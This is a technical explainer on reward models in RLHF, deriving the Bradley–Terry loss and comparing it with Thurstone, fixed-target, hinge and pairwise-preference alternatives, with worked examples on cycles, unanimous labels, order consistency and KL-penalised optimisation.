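# Whether Reward Models Need the Bradley–Terry Objective

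## What a reward model learns from pairwise choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to write responses people prefer. A reward model stands in for those people by taking a prompt and a response and returning one number, meant to reflect how good the response is. Programs can check arithmetic, but nobody has written one that checks whether a letter of condolence is good, so developers collect human judgements and fit the reward model to them. In most projects, people choose between two responses, and developers turn these choices into scores with a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

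### From a language model to one number

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Its last layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with a much smaller linear layer, which multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to produce a single number. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early and influential example, started from a model that already wrote summaries and added a linear layer with random weights.

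The recipe has hardly changed since. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still calls it standard, and notes that training and use both discard the output at every token but the response's last. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on a family of NVIDIA reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) put their linear layer on top of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, and trained it for one pass over 82,000 preference pairs.

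A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for which response the annotator chose. Annotators can also rank several responses at once, and the ranking can then be split into pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT models ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The researchers extracted every pair from each ranking, so nine responses gave 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking share many responses, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

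*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reports two findings that favour asking people to compare responses rather than score them. In early experiments, people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently on an absolute scale, and on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numbers. But comparisons are noisy too. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a second labeller would have reversed more than a quarter of the labels. Treating each label as a fact about which response is better would introduce many errors, which is one reason to work with probabilities.

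### Deriving the loss

Bradley and Terry gave each contestant a positive strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b),

and a contestant with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times in four. Reward models use scores that can be negative, so write each strength as the exponential of a score: a = exp(r_A) and b = exp(r_B). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) gives

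P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(d), where d = r_A − r_B.

The difference d between the two scores is the reward gap, and the probability depends on the scores only through this gap. A link function is a curve that turns the gap into a probability. The Bradley–Terry model uses the sigmoid σ, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when d is zero.

Training follows the principle of maximum likelihood: pick the weights under which the recorded choices were most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. Each pair then contributes

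loss = −log σ(d), with d = score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one.

This is the Bradley–Terry (BT) loss. Suppose a reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the probability σ(1.5) is 0.818, and the loss is −log 0.818 = 0.201 (natural log). If the annotator had chosen the other response, the gap would be −1.5, the probability 0.182 and the loss 1.701.

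| Scores (chosen, rejected) | Gap d | Probability σ(d) | Loss | Loss if the label is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 | 1.701 |
| 12.0, 10.5 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 | 1.701 |
| 4.0, 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 3.049 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The slope of the loss with respect to d, −(1 − σ(d)), determines how strongly each pair affects the weights. In the example, the slope has a magnitude of 0.182 and training widens the gap. With the label reversed, the magnitude is 0.818 and training moves the gap in the opposite direction. Labels the model considered unlikely therefore have much more effect than labels on pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin. The slope never reaches zero, so if every annotator always chose the same response, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew without limit.

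The reward gap d between two responses stays finite because annotators disagree. If 80% of them prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.8, which means a gap of log 4, or about 1.39. So with enough data and flexibility, a reward model learns the log-odds that people prefer one response to another. Each label records only which response won, so the model learns the size of the gap from how often annotators agree.

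### What the loss leaves open

The second row of the table adds 10 to both scores in the first, which leaves the loss unchanged because the constant cancels in the subtraction: (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B. Since both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and the loss gives no reason to think that a recipe that scored 2.0 is better than a poem that scored 1.0.

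Researchers set the zero point of the reward scale by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* sets it so that the human-written reference summaries have an average reward of zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifts each reward model so that the untrained policy's responses have an average reward of zero.

The BT loss does depend on the scale of the scores. The third row of the table doubles both scores of the first, which raises the probability from 0.818 to 0.953. The order of the two responses stays the same, but on data in which people agree with that order 82% of the time, the loss would be higher for the third row.

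### How the score steers a language model

The language model that writes the responses is called the policy. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but requires generating n responses for every one delivered. Only the order of the scores matters, and Gao and colleagues' recentring and rescaling did not change that order.

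The other use is reinforcement learning, which does change the weights. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Most versions also penalise the policy for drifting away from its starting point. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues used, the algorithm maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

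where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy under training and π₀ the policy it started from. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. Adding a constant to every score raises the average for all policies alike, so the best policy stays the same. Doubling every score does not have that property, because it has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

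Wang and colleagues drop the penalty. They generate eight responses to each prompt, then subtract the group's mean score from each response's score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction removes any constant added to all the scores, and the division removes their overall scale, but the relative sizes of the gaps between scores in a group still affect training.

Either method can over-optimise a policy against the reward model. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of a human, trained smaller proxy models on its choices, and then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original policy measures the amount of optimisation. It equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for the best of 16 and about 10 for the best of 60,000. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward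 optimization* (2026) restates the finding as a law in which true reward at first grows roughly with the square root of the permitted divergence and, past some point, declines. A reward model has to rank ordinary responses well and stay accurate on the high-scoring responses that optimisation finds.

### From contests to language models

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo studied the Bradley–Terry model in the 1920s, before Bradley and Terry did. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve with different units, so a reward gap of 1.5 corresponds to a lead of about 261 Elo points.

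*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the formula into deep reinforcement learning. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They scored each clip by adding up the predicted reward at each step, then applied the sigmoid to the difference between the two scores, explicitly comparing the method to Elo. They also modified the formula to assume that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people make some mistakes even when the difference is obvious. The predicted probability becomes 0.9σ(d) + 0.05, where d is the difference in scores. A difference of 1.5 then gives a probability of 0.786 instead of 0.818, and the probability never exceeds 0.95, however large the difference.

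Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models, but their annotators picked the best of four texts, and the loss extended the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. With 5,000 of these choices, they trained a model to continue stories in a given style, and people preferred its output to the original model's 86% of the time. The 2020 work on summaries used pairs, and InstructGPT applied the pairwise loss to a wide range of instructions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls models trained with this loss the most common kind of reward model, and adds that no single best practice has emerged from the many published modifications of the loss.

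### Three things called Bradley–Terry

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public chatbot arena, which ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, with over 26,000 matches per model on average. The classical Bradley–Terry method applies directly to the arena, estimating a separate score for each language model. In reward modelling, the items compared are individual responses, and each typically appears in only one comparison. A hundred responses therefore come with fifty comparisons, far too few to estimate a hundred separate scores, and in use the model has to score responses that nobody has compared. It can do this because it computes each score from the text, so evidence about one response carries over to others like it.

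People use "Bradley–Terry" to refer to a model of human choice, a loss, and an architecture, which don't always occur together.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring response A to response B is the sigmoid of the true difference in quality. The loss can still train a useful reward model when this assumption is false. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the simulated annotator always picked the response with the higher gold score, so its choices lacked the randomness that the model assumes. Optimizing against the proxy models trained on those labels still raised the gold score up to a point, although the proxies' probabilities were miscalibrated and the researchers had to rescale them afterwards.

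The architecture scores each response separately and subtracts one score from the other, so swapping the responses swaps the prediction. It also rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C. This restriction comes from giving each response a single score, so changing the loss would not remove it, although *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) raises it as an objection to the Bradley–Terry model. A model that read both responses together could represent a cycle and train on the same log-likelihood. Most alternatives to the Bradley–Terry objective keep the single score and replace the loss. They classify each response as a winner or a loser, allow for ties, use the strength of the preference, predict absolute ratings, or combine ratings with comparisons.

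Which of the three a useful reward model needs depends on how one measures usefulness. The easiest measure is agreement with choices held out from training, but disagreement among labellers limits how high it can go. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, about as often as those labellers agreed with one another, and the choices of labellers they had not seen 69.6% of the time. Differences between objectives are hard to detect when accuracy is already so close to the rate at which labellers agree.

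Sun and colleagues propose a different standard, agreement with the order of the true rewards, arguing that optimisation needs a reliable ranking but not accurate probabilities. Nobody can observe the true order with human annotators, so experiments that use this standard need a simulated annotator. The quality of the final policy is the measure closest to what developers want, and the other two measures don't fully determine it. Wang and colleagues found that reward models with low scores on RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, typically produced poorly aligned policies, but that the model with the highest score did not necessarily produce the best one.

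## What the Bradley–Terry model assumes about human choices

A 70% chance that people prefer response A to response B could mean that 70% of annotators would always choose A, or that every annotator would choose A 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model is compatible with both, but it requires the probabilities for different pairs to be related in a particular way. This requirement follows from a few premises about how people choose.

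### The premises behind the sigmoid

Sun and colleagues write out the premises for reward modelling, which the early RLHF papers had left implicit:

1. Each response to a prompt has a fixed true utility r.
2. An annotator perceives that utility with an error e, which varies with the annotator and the response, and chooses the response with the higher perceived utility.
3. The difference between the two errors follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped distribution in which a value falls below t with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

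The annotator chooses A when r_A + e_A > r_B + e_B, or equivalently when the error difference e_B − e_A is less than the reward gap d = r_A − r_B. Under the third premise, this has probability σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

A third response seems to cause trouble. The error difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, and the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. But these two differences share B's error, so they are not independent. If each error independently follows a Gumbel distribution, in which a value falls below t with probability exp(−exp(−t)), every difference is logistic. To see this, suppose that A's error is t. A then wins if B's error is below t + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−(t + d))). Averaging over all values of t, weighted by the Gumbel density exp(−t) exp(−exp(−t)), gives

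P(A chosen) = ∫ exp(−t) exp(−exp(−t)(1 + exp(−d))) dt,

and substituting u = exp(−t) turns this into

∫₀^∞ exp(−u(1 + exp(−d))) du = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = σ(d).

The premises are sufficient for the Bradley–Terry model but not necessary. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the model also holds whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt come independently from two separate distributions. A developer can arrange this without any human choices by taking every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one. The score of a response is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the strong model to its probability under the weak one, so it indicates which model probably wrote the response.

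### Gaussian errors instead of logistic ones

Nothing about human judgement favours the Gumbel distribution over others. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a model of comparisons with Gaussian errors in 1927, 25 years before Bradley and Terry published theirs. If the difference between the errors is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the model differs from Bradley–Terry only in its link function, and the probability of choosing A is Φ(d), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t.

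The standard logistic distribution is wider than the standard Gaussian, so comparing them fairly requires rescaling one of them. The reward model can compensate for this change by rescaling its scores. Dividing the gap by 1.702 before applying Φ brings the two curves within one percentage point of each other everywhere.

| Gap d | Logistic errors, σ(d) | Gaussian errors, Φ(d/1.702) |
|---|---|---|
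| 0.5 | 0.6225 | 0.6155 |
| 1 | 0.7311 | 0.7216 |
| 2 | 0.8808 | 0.8800 |
| 3 | 0.9526 | 0.9610 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.9998 |

Telling the Bradley–Terry model apart from Thurstone's would take an unrealistic number of labels. Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 85.7% of the time. Thurstone's model predicts 86.5% from the same two rates. Even an experimenter who knew those two rates exactly would need roughly 7,000 labels comparing A with C to distinguish the predictions, and preference datasets often have one label per pair.

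The curves differ more in the tails. At a gap of 6, the lower-scored response wins about once in 400 comparisons under the sigmoid and about once in 4,700 under the rescaled Gaussian. If an annotator mislabels such a pair, the slope of the BT loss has a magnitude just under its limit of 1, while the Gaussian slope is about 2.2 and keeps growing with the gap. Careless labels therefore do less damage under the sigmoid, which is a practical reason to use it whether or not people's errors are logistic. Sun and colleagues say the sigmoid is usually chosen for its better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

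### Why one comparison per response can be enough

The number of random comparisons needed to estimate a separate score for each of N contestants grows at least in proportion to N log N. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) explain this bound by analogy with sorting in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their earlier paper. Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, needs about N log N comparisons on average even when every comparison is correct. Ignoring constant factors, 100,000 responses would need more than a million comparisons. A dataset that uses each response once has only 50,000, and nothing in it links one pair to another, so separate scores would have no common scale.

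Reward models compute scores from the text instead. In the simplest version, which dates from 1973, the score is a weighted sum of the text's features, r = w·f, so the number of unknowns is the number of weights, however many responses there are. The gap between two responses' scores is then w·(f_A − f_B), and minimising the BT loss becomes ordinary logistic regression on the difference in features. Sports analysts can similarly rate a new team from its budget and line-up before it has played a match.

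Sun and colleagues prove that as comparisons accumulate, the preference probabilities predicted by a neural network trained this way approach the true ones, and its reward gaps approach the true gaps over most of the feature space. The network therefore recovers the true reward up to an additive constant. The proof assumes that the features are fixed and that the true reward is a smooth function of them, so responses with similar features have similar rewards. It also assumes that the network has a suitable size and bounded weights, and that training ends close to the lowest achievable loss.

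The proof also requires that most pairs are not too far apart in reward, so that preference probabilities are rarely close to 0 or 1. Near those extremes, a small error in the probability causes a large error in the estimated reward gap. Mistaking 50% for 51% changes the estimate by 0.04, while mistaking 98% for 99% changes it by 0.70.

The more features there are, the more slowly the theorem's error bound shrinks as data is added. With 100 features, a smoothness exponent of 2 and the most favourable value of the theorem's other parameter, halving the bound's main term takes about 67 million times as much data. Hidden states in large language models have thousands of entries. Yet developers train useful reward models on tens of thousands of pairs, so the features must organise responses much more helpfully than the theorem assumes.

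Such guarantees don't require the sigmoid. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a family of comparison models that includes Thurstone's. The result bounds regret, the true reward lost by picking the response with the highest learned score, and the bound shrinks faster with more data when annotators clearly prefer the best response to the alternatives. This need not conflict with Sun and colleagues' advice to compare responses of similar quality, because a model can pick the best response without estimating precisely how much better it is.

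### Cyclic preferences

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. To predict 70%, the sigmoid needs a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Three such gaps would add up to 2.54, but for any three scores

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the BT loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. The reward model then predicts 50% for every pair, which gives an average loss of 0.693, compared with 0.611 for the true probabilities. A larger network would not help because, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out, the score gaps sum to zero even when the model's features preserve every distinction between responses.

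Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three people. One ranks the responses C, A, B, another B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person has a fixed utility for every response, but the Bradley–Terry model wrongly assumes that all three share the same utilities and that their disagreements are random errors.

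When the pairs are not equally common, the scores differ for reasons unrelated to quality. Munos and colleagues prove that at the optimum, the model correctly predicts each response's average win rate against the responses in the data. In the 70% cycle, suppose the policy that generated the data produced A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. C is often compared with A, which it usually beats, so C's average win rate is 55%, while B's is 45%. The best-fitting scores are about 0.20 for C, 0 for A and −0.20 for B. The reward model therefore ranks C above B, although 70% of people prefer B to C. If the policy had produced mostly B, A would have scored highest.

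Pukdee and colleagues explain that the BT loss is, up to constants, the average KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears. If the true preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, an unrestricted reward model with enough data recovers them. Otherwise, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, and which one is closest depends on the pairs that developers collected.

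Other ways of training a single score have the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes this objection to link functions in general. Absolute ratings don't help in the three-person example either, because the ratings Munos and colleagues assign to the annotators' opinions average exactly 5 for each response. Averages could break the tie if some annotators felt more strongly than others, but a list of winners doesn't record how strongly they felt.

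Munos and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a preference model that takes both responses as input and directly predicts the probability that one is preferred to the other. They look for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy. In the symmetric cycle, this policy produces A, B and C a third of the time each. They argue that this suits a divided population better than maximising a reward. When three groups of nearly equal size create a cycle, the reward-maximising policy always gives the same response, and a slight change in the groups' sizes can change that response, whereas the Nash policy's proportions change gradually. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same approach to diffusion models, which are best known for generating images.

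A KL penalty weakens the case against reward maximisation. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the scores are nearly equal, the policy therefore changes little. Scoring responses individually also takes less computation than comparing every pair. For 16 responses, it takes 16 reward model evaluations instead of 120 comparisons.

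Ordinary preference data makes it hard to tell how much cycles matter. Observing a cycle directly requires pairwise comparisons among the same three responses, and a dataset that uses each response only once has no such comparisons. The InstructGPT labellers ranked several responses to the same prompt, but a single ranking can't contain a cycle.

### When the labels all go one way

If annotators always choose A over B, the BT loss has no finite optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, work out the consequence for the policy. The best policy under a KL penalty satisfies

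π(A)/π(B) = [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] × exp(d/β).

If 80% of people prefer A to B, the reward gap is log 4, and with β = 1 the policy's odds of producing A rather than B rise by a factor of 4. If the gap is infinite, so is the factor, and the policy never produces B, however large the penalty β is.

Datasets contain far more unanimous pairs than they would if the whole population labeled every pair. A pair with one label is always unanimous, and if 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

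Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues defend reward models by pointing out that, in practice, developers regularise a separately trained reward model, which therefore underfits unanimous labels and avoids infinite scores. The criticism applies more strongly to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model and so loses this protection. But the protection comes from how developers train the reward model, not from the loss itself. A network that orders every training pair correctly can always lower its BT loss by doubling its scores, so the size of the gaps between scores depends partly on when training stops. Even with Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers, a unanimous pair has no finite optimum.

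*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defends the model on different grounds, noting that scaling up the rewards can bring a model of random choice close to deterministic choice, so it can still fit a reward function to unanimous labels. That is enough for best-of-n sampling, but in reinforcement learning the larger rewards weaken the KL penalty.

Maximising log-odds can be a problem even when they are finite. Raising a win probability from 98% to 98.7% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 60%, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest may be undesirable. Munos and colleagues construct a case in which the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, yet the policy people prefer less often has the higher average reward. One policy gives a poor response with score 0 two-thirds of the time and an excellent one with score log 9 the rest of the time, for an average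 reward of 0.73. The other always gives a middling response with score log 2, or 0.69. People prefer the second policy's response 50.5% of the time. The margin is tiny, and the conflict arises only because a constraint stops the policy from always giving the excellent response, but a KL penalty can act as such a constraint.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the log-odds with the win probability. IPO trains the policy directly, using a squared error that pulls the gap towards a fixed target. A reward model can use the same idea with the loss (d − ½)², where d is again the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. If a share p of annotators chooses A over B, the loss is lowest when A's score minus B's is p − ½, which is 0.3 at 80% agreement and 0.5 when everyone agrees.

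### Which objections concern the sigmoid

The three alternatives in this table solve different problems.

| Problem | Gaussian link function | Squared error with a fixed target | Model that reads both responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are not logistic | Fits if they are Gaussian | Needs no error distribution | Needs no error distribution |
| Labels all go one way | No finite optimum | Gap stays finite | Can predict a probability near 1 without assigning scores |
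| Preferences form a symmetric cycle | Equal scores | Equal scores | Can represent the cycle |

Only the objection about the shape of the errors is specific to the sigmoid, and Thurstone's model shows that this shape usually matters little. Maximum-likelihood training can produce unbounded score gaps with any link function that approaches 1 without reaching it, but a different loss can remove them. Cycles are a reason to consider a model that compares responses directly, but not a reason to change the objective of a model that still gives each response a single score.

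## Whether getting the order right is enough

The sigmoid, Thurstone's curve and the squared error with a fixed target produce reward gaps of different sizes from the same labels. Sun and colleagues argue that the sizes don't matter because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, which would make the Bradley–Terry objective one workable choice among several.

### The argument from use

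Developers use a reward model to pick good responses, and picking the better of two responses takes no knowledge of how much better it is. If the learned score r̂ always rises with the true reward r, the response with the highest score also has the highest reward. Sun and colleagues therefore require only that

(r̂_A − r̂_B)(r_A − r_B) > 0

for any two responses A and B, so that the learned gap and the true gap have the same sign.

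*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes in a passage on RLHF that minimising the BT loss also fits the predicted win probabilities to people's actual choices. This is harder than getting the order right. A model that predicts a 99% win rate where the true rate is 60% still orders the two responses correctly, but it greatly overestimates the probability. Sun and colleagues point out that neural classifiers are often overconfident, and that people use them anyway because their decisions are accurate.

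A reward model that matched every preference probability would also rank responses in the right order, provided that people choose the better response more than half the time. Bradley–Terry training is therefore sufficient, but not necessary if order is all that matters.

Sun and colleagues' condition also covers the order of responses to different prompts. A BT model trained on same-prompt pairs may not meet it, because adding a constant to all of one prompt's rewards doesn't change the loss. Best-of-n sampling needs only the correct order within each prompt, because it picks among responses to one prompt.

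### What the formal guarantee requires

Nobody can observe the true order, so Sun and colleagues work from noisy labels. They assume that an annotator picks the better response with probability ξ(g), where g is the size of the true gap and ξ is a function that increases with the gap and stays between one half and 1. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are both special cases. Their formal definition of order consistency is the probability that the model's order agrees with an annotator's label:

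P(h = Ĥ),

where h is the annotator's choice and Ĥ is the model's. Call this label agreement, to keep it apart from agreement with the true rewards.

Their Proposition 9 connects the two. Suppose label agreement is at least 1 − δε, where δ lies between 0 and 1 and ε is below 0.15. Suppose also that annotators are right with probability at least

ε + √(1 − 3ε + ε²)

on all but a share κ of pairs. Then the model orders at least a share 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs correctly. The proof relies on Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its average. If the model disagrees with 1% of labels overall, for example, then the gap sizes at which it disagrees with 10% or more can account for at most a tenth of the pairs.

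These conditions are demanding. Since δ is below 1 and ε is below 0.15, label agreement has to exceed 85%. At ε = 0.1, annotators have to be right about 94% of the time, and the guarantee is still under 60%. Whatever the choice of δ and ε, and even with κ at zero, the guarantee is better than chance only if label agreement exceeds 98.4%. The peer-reviewed version of the paper (Sun et al., 2025) keeps the same conditions.

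Sun and colleagues consider two responses drawn from one language model, with rewards that follow a Gaussian distribution, and annotators of varying reliability. The share of correct labels is 67.5%, 72.5%, 77.8% or 84.3%, depending on how reliable the annotators are and how much the rewards vary. No model can agree with fresh labels more often than the true order does, so label agreement stays below 85% in all four cases. They prove that comparing responses to different prompts would raise the share of correct labels, because the rewards tend to lie further apart.

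Human labels probably fall short too. If two annotators err independently and each is right with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The InstructGPT labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives a q of about 84%. If q varies from pair to pair, its average is lower.

A shorter argument gives a tighter bound than Proposition 9. The model's order can be wrong only where the label is wrong or where the model disagrees with the label. If annotators are right on 95% of pairs and the model agrees with 93% of labels, the order is wrong on at most 5% + 7% = 12% of pairs. Proposition 9 gives no guarantee at these rates, partly because its proof multiplies by the annotators' accuracy twice. But the shorter argument also fails when labels are noisy. If annotators are right on 72% of pairs and the model agrees with 70% of labels, the bound rises to 28% + 30% = 58% of pairs.

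### Why noisy labels can still reveal the order

Both bounds count every wrong label as a possible model error, but with enough data, wrong labels partly cancel out. If annotators label a pair correctly with probability q, where q is above one half, a model that orders the pair correctly agrees with a share q of the labels, while one that orders it wrongly agrees with only 1 − q. The same holds for every other pair, so the true order gives the highest possible label agreement, whether annotators are right 95% of the time or 55%.

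This supports Sun and colleagues' conclusion much better than Proposition 9 does. Noise makes the order harder to find but doesn't change which order is best. If annotators were right on 67.5% of labels for every pair, a perfect model would match 67.5% of the labels, and a model that misordered a tenth of the pairs would match 64%. Detecting that difference takes a lot of labels.

But the argument works only if annotators are right more than half the time on every pair, and Sun and colleagues assume this only on average at each gap size. Suppose annotators like long responses, so they choose the better response 90% of the time when it is longer and 30% of the time when it is shorter. If the two cases are equally common, annotators are right 60% of the time, which satisfies the assumption. But a model that always prefers the longer response agrees with 80% of the labels, while the true order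 agrees with only 60%. No pairwise loss can fix this, because most labels favour the worse response when it is longer.

A second gap in the argument concerns models that order responses well but imperfectly, as all reward models do in practice. Suppose one reward model ranks the best of ten responses last, another ranks the worst first, and both order the other nine correctly. Each misorders nine of the 45 pairs, so both have an order consistency of 80%. But in best-of-10 sampling, the first model selects the second-best response, while the second selects the worst.

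Regret captures this difference, because it counts the true reward lost. Luo and colleagues bound it by a constant times

(squared error of the learned reward)^(1/(3 − 2α)),

where α runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when annotators clearly prefer the best response. Without any condition on clarity the exponent is one third, so halving the bound takes an eightfold fall in squared error. As α approaches 1, a twofold fall is enough.

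### Where the size of the gaps matters

In best-of-n sampling, only the order of the scores matters. Squaring positive scores, taking their logarithms, or stretching the top of the scale doesn't change which response ranks first.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is different. Write the quantity that training maximises for one prompt as

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))],

and define a candidate policy π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging the definition gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the whole expression into

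β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π*.

The probabilities of responses therefore depend on the exponentials of their scores, so the size of the difference between scores matters as well as the order. Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start and β = 1. With the order unchanged, a gap of 1 gives the better response a probability of 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

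A developer could undo this change by tripling β. Changes to the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards are harder to undo. Take three equally likely responses with true rewards 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model that scores them 0, 1.9 and 2. With β = 1, the middle response should get a probability of 24%, but under the learned scores it gets 44%. No single β gives the right probabilities for all three. The group normalisation that Wang and colleagues use in place of a KL penalty has the same weakness. With the true rewards, the middle response gets a normalised score of zero, so training doesn't push it either way. With the learned scores, it gets 0.65, almost as much as the best response's 0.76.

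If the learned scores have the right order, the optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies the probability of better responses by larger factors, so its average true reward for each prompt is at least as high as the original policy's. But it may gain less reward than it could for the same KL divergence. As β approaches zero, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the top-scored response, so the sizes of the gaps between scores again stop mattering.

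The sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter whenever training has to trade one outcome against another. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 for certain and the other is a coin flip between 0 and 2.1. The coin flip has the higher average, 1.05. Now replace each reward with its square root, which preserves the order of the outcomes. The certain option still gives 1, but the coin flip now averages about 0.72, so the certain option becomes the preferred one.

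Training a language model can involve such trade-offs because all prompts share one set of weights. Using the same numbers as in the coin flip, one policy might earn a reward of 1 on each of two prompts, while another earns 0 on the first and 2.1 on the second. If the network can't combine the strengths of both, training has to favor one policy over the other. Best-of-n sampling avoids the problem by treating each prompt separately.

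Sun and colleagues limit their claim to settings such as sampling-based optimisation and contextual bandits, in which a program chooses one action at a time and sees its reward. The second premise holds in those settings, but it doesn't extend to the reinforcement learning that most RLHF projects use.

The BT loss sets the gap between two responses' scores to the log-odds that one is preferred to the other, but leaves the zero point free. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), a report on a reward model for images and text, is therefore only partly right to describe the loss as learning only the relative ranking of responses, without calibrating absolute scores. The gaps may still not be the right size. If annotators' errors aren't logistic, the log-odds scale is a convention, but it still gives small gaps to pairs that split annotators evenly and large gaps to pairs with a clear favorite.

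### Pairwise losses that aim at order

Gradient-based training can't directly maximize the share of pairs that a reward model orders correctly, because that share doesn't change when the weights move slightly, except when two scores cross. If order is the goal, developers therefore need a smoother substitute. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested several on Skywork AI's reward models in *Skywork-Reward*.

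The hinge loss, familiar from support vector machines, is

max(0, m − d),

where d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's and m is a margin that the developer sets. The loss is zero once the gap reaches m, so unanimous labels no longer drive the gap towards infinity. The BT loss is a close relative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives it in the equivalent form log(1 + exp(−d)), which is nearly zero for large positive gaps and nearly −d for large negative ones, like a hinge with m = 0 and a rounded corner.

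The squared-margin loss is (d − m)², and with m = ½ it is the fixed-target loss that IPO suggests. Unlike the hinge loss, it also penalises gaps wider than m.

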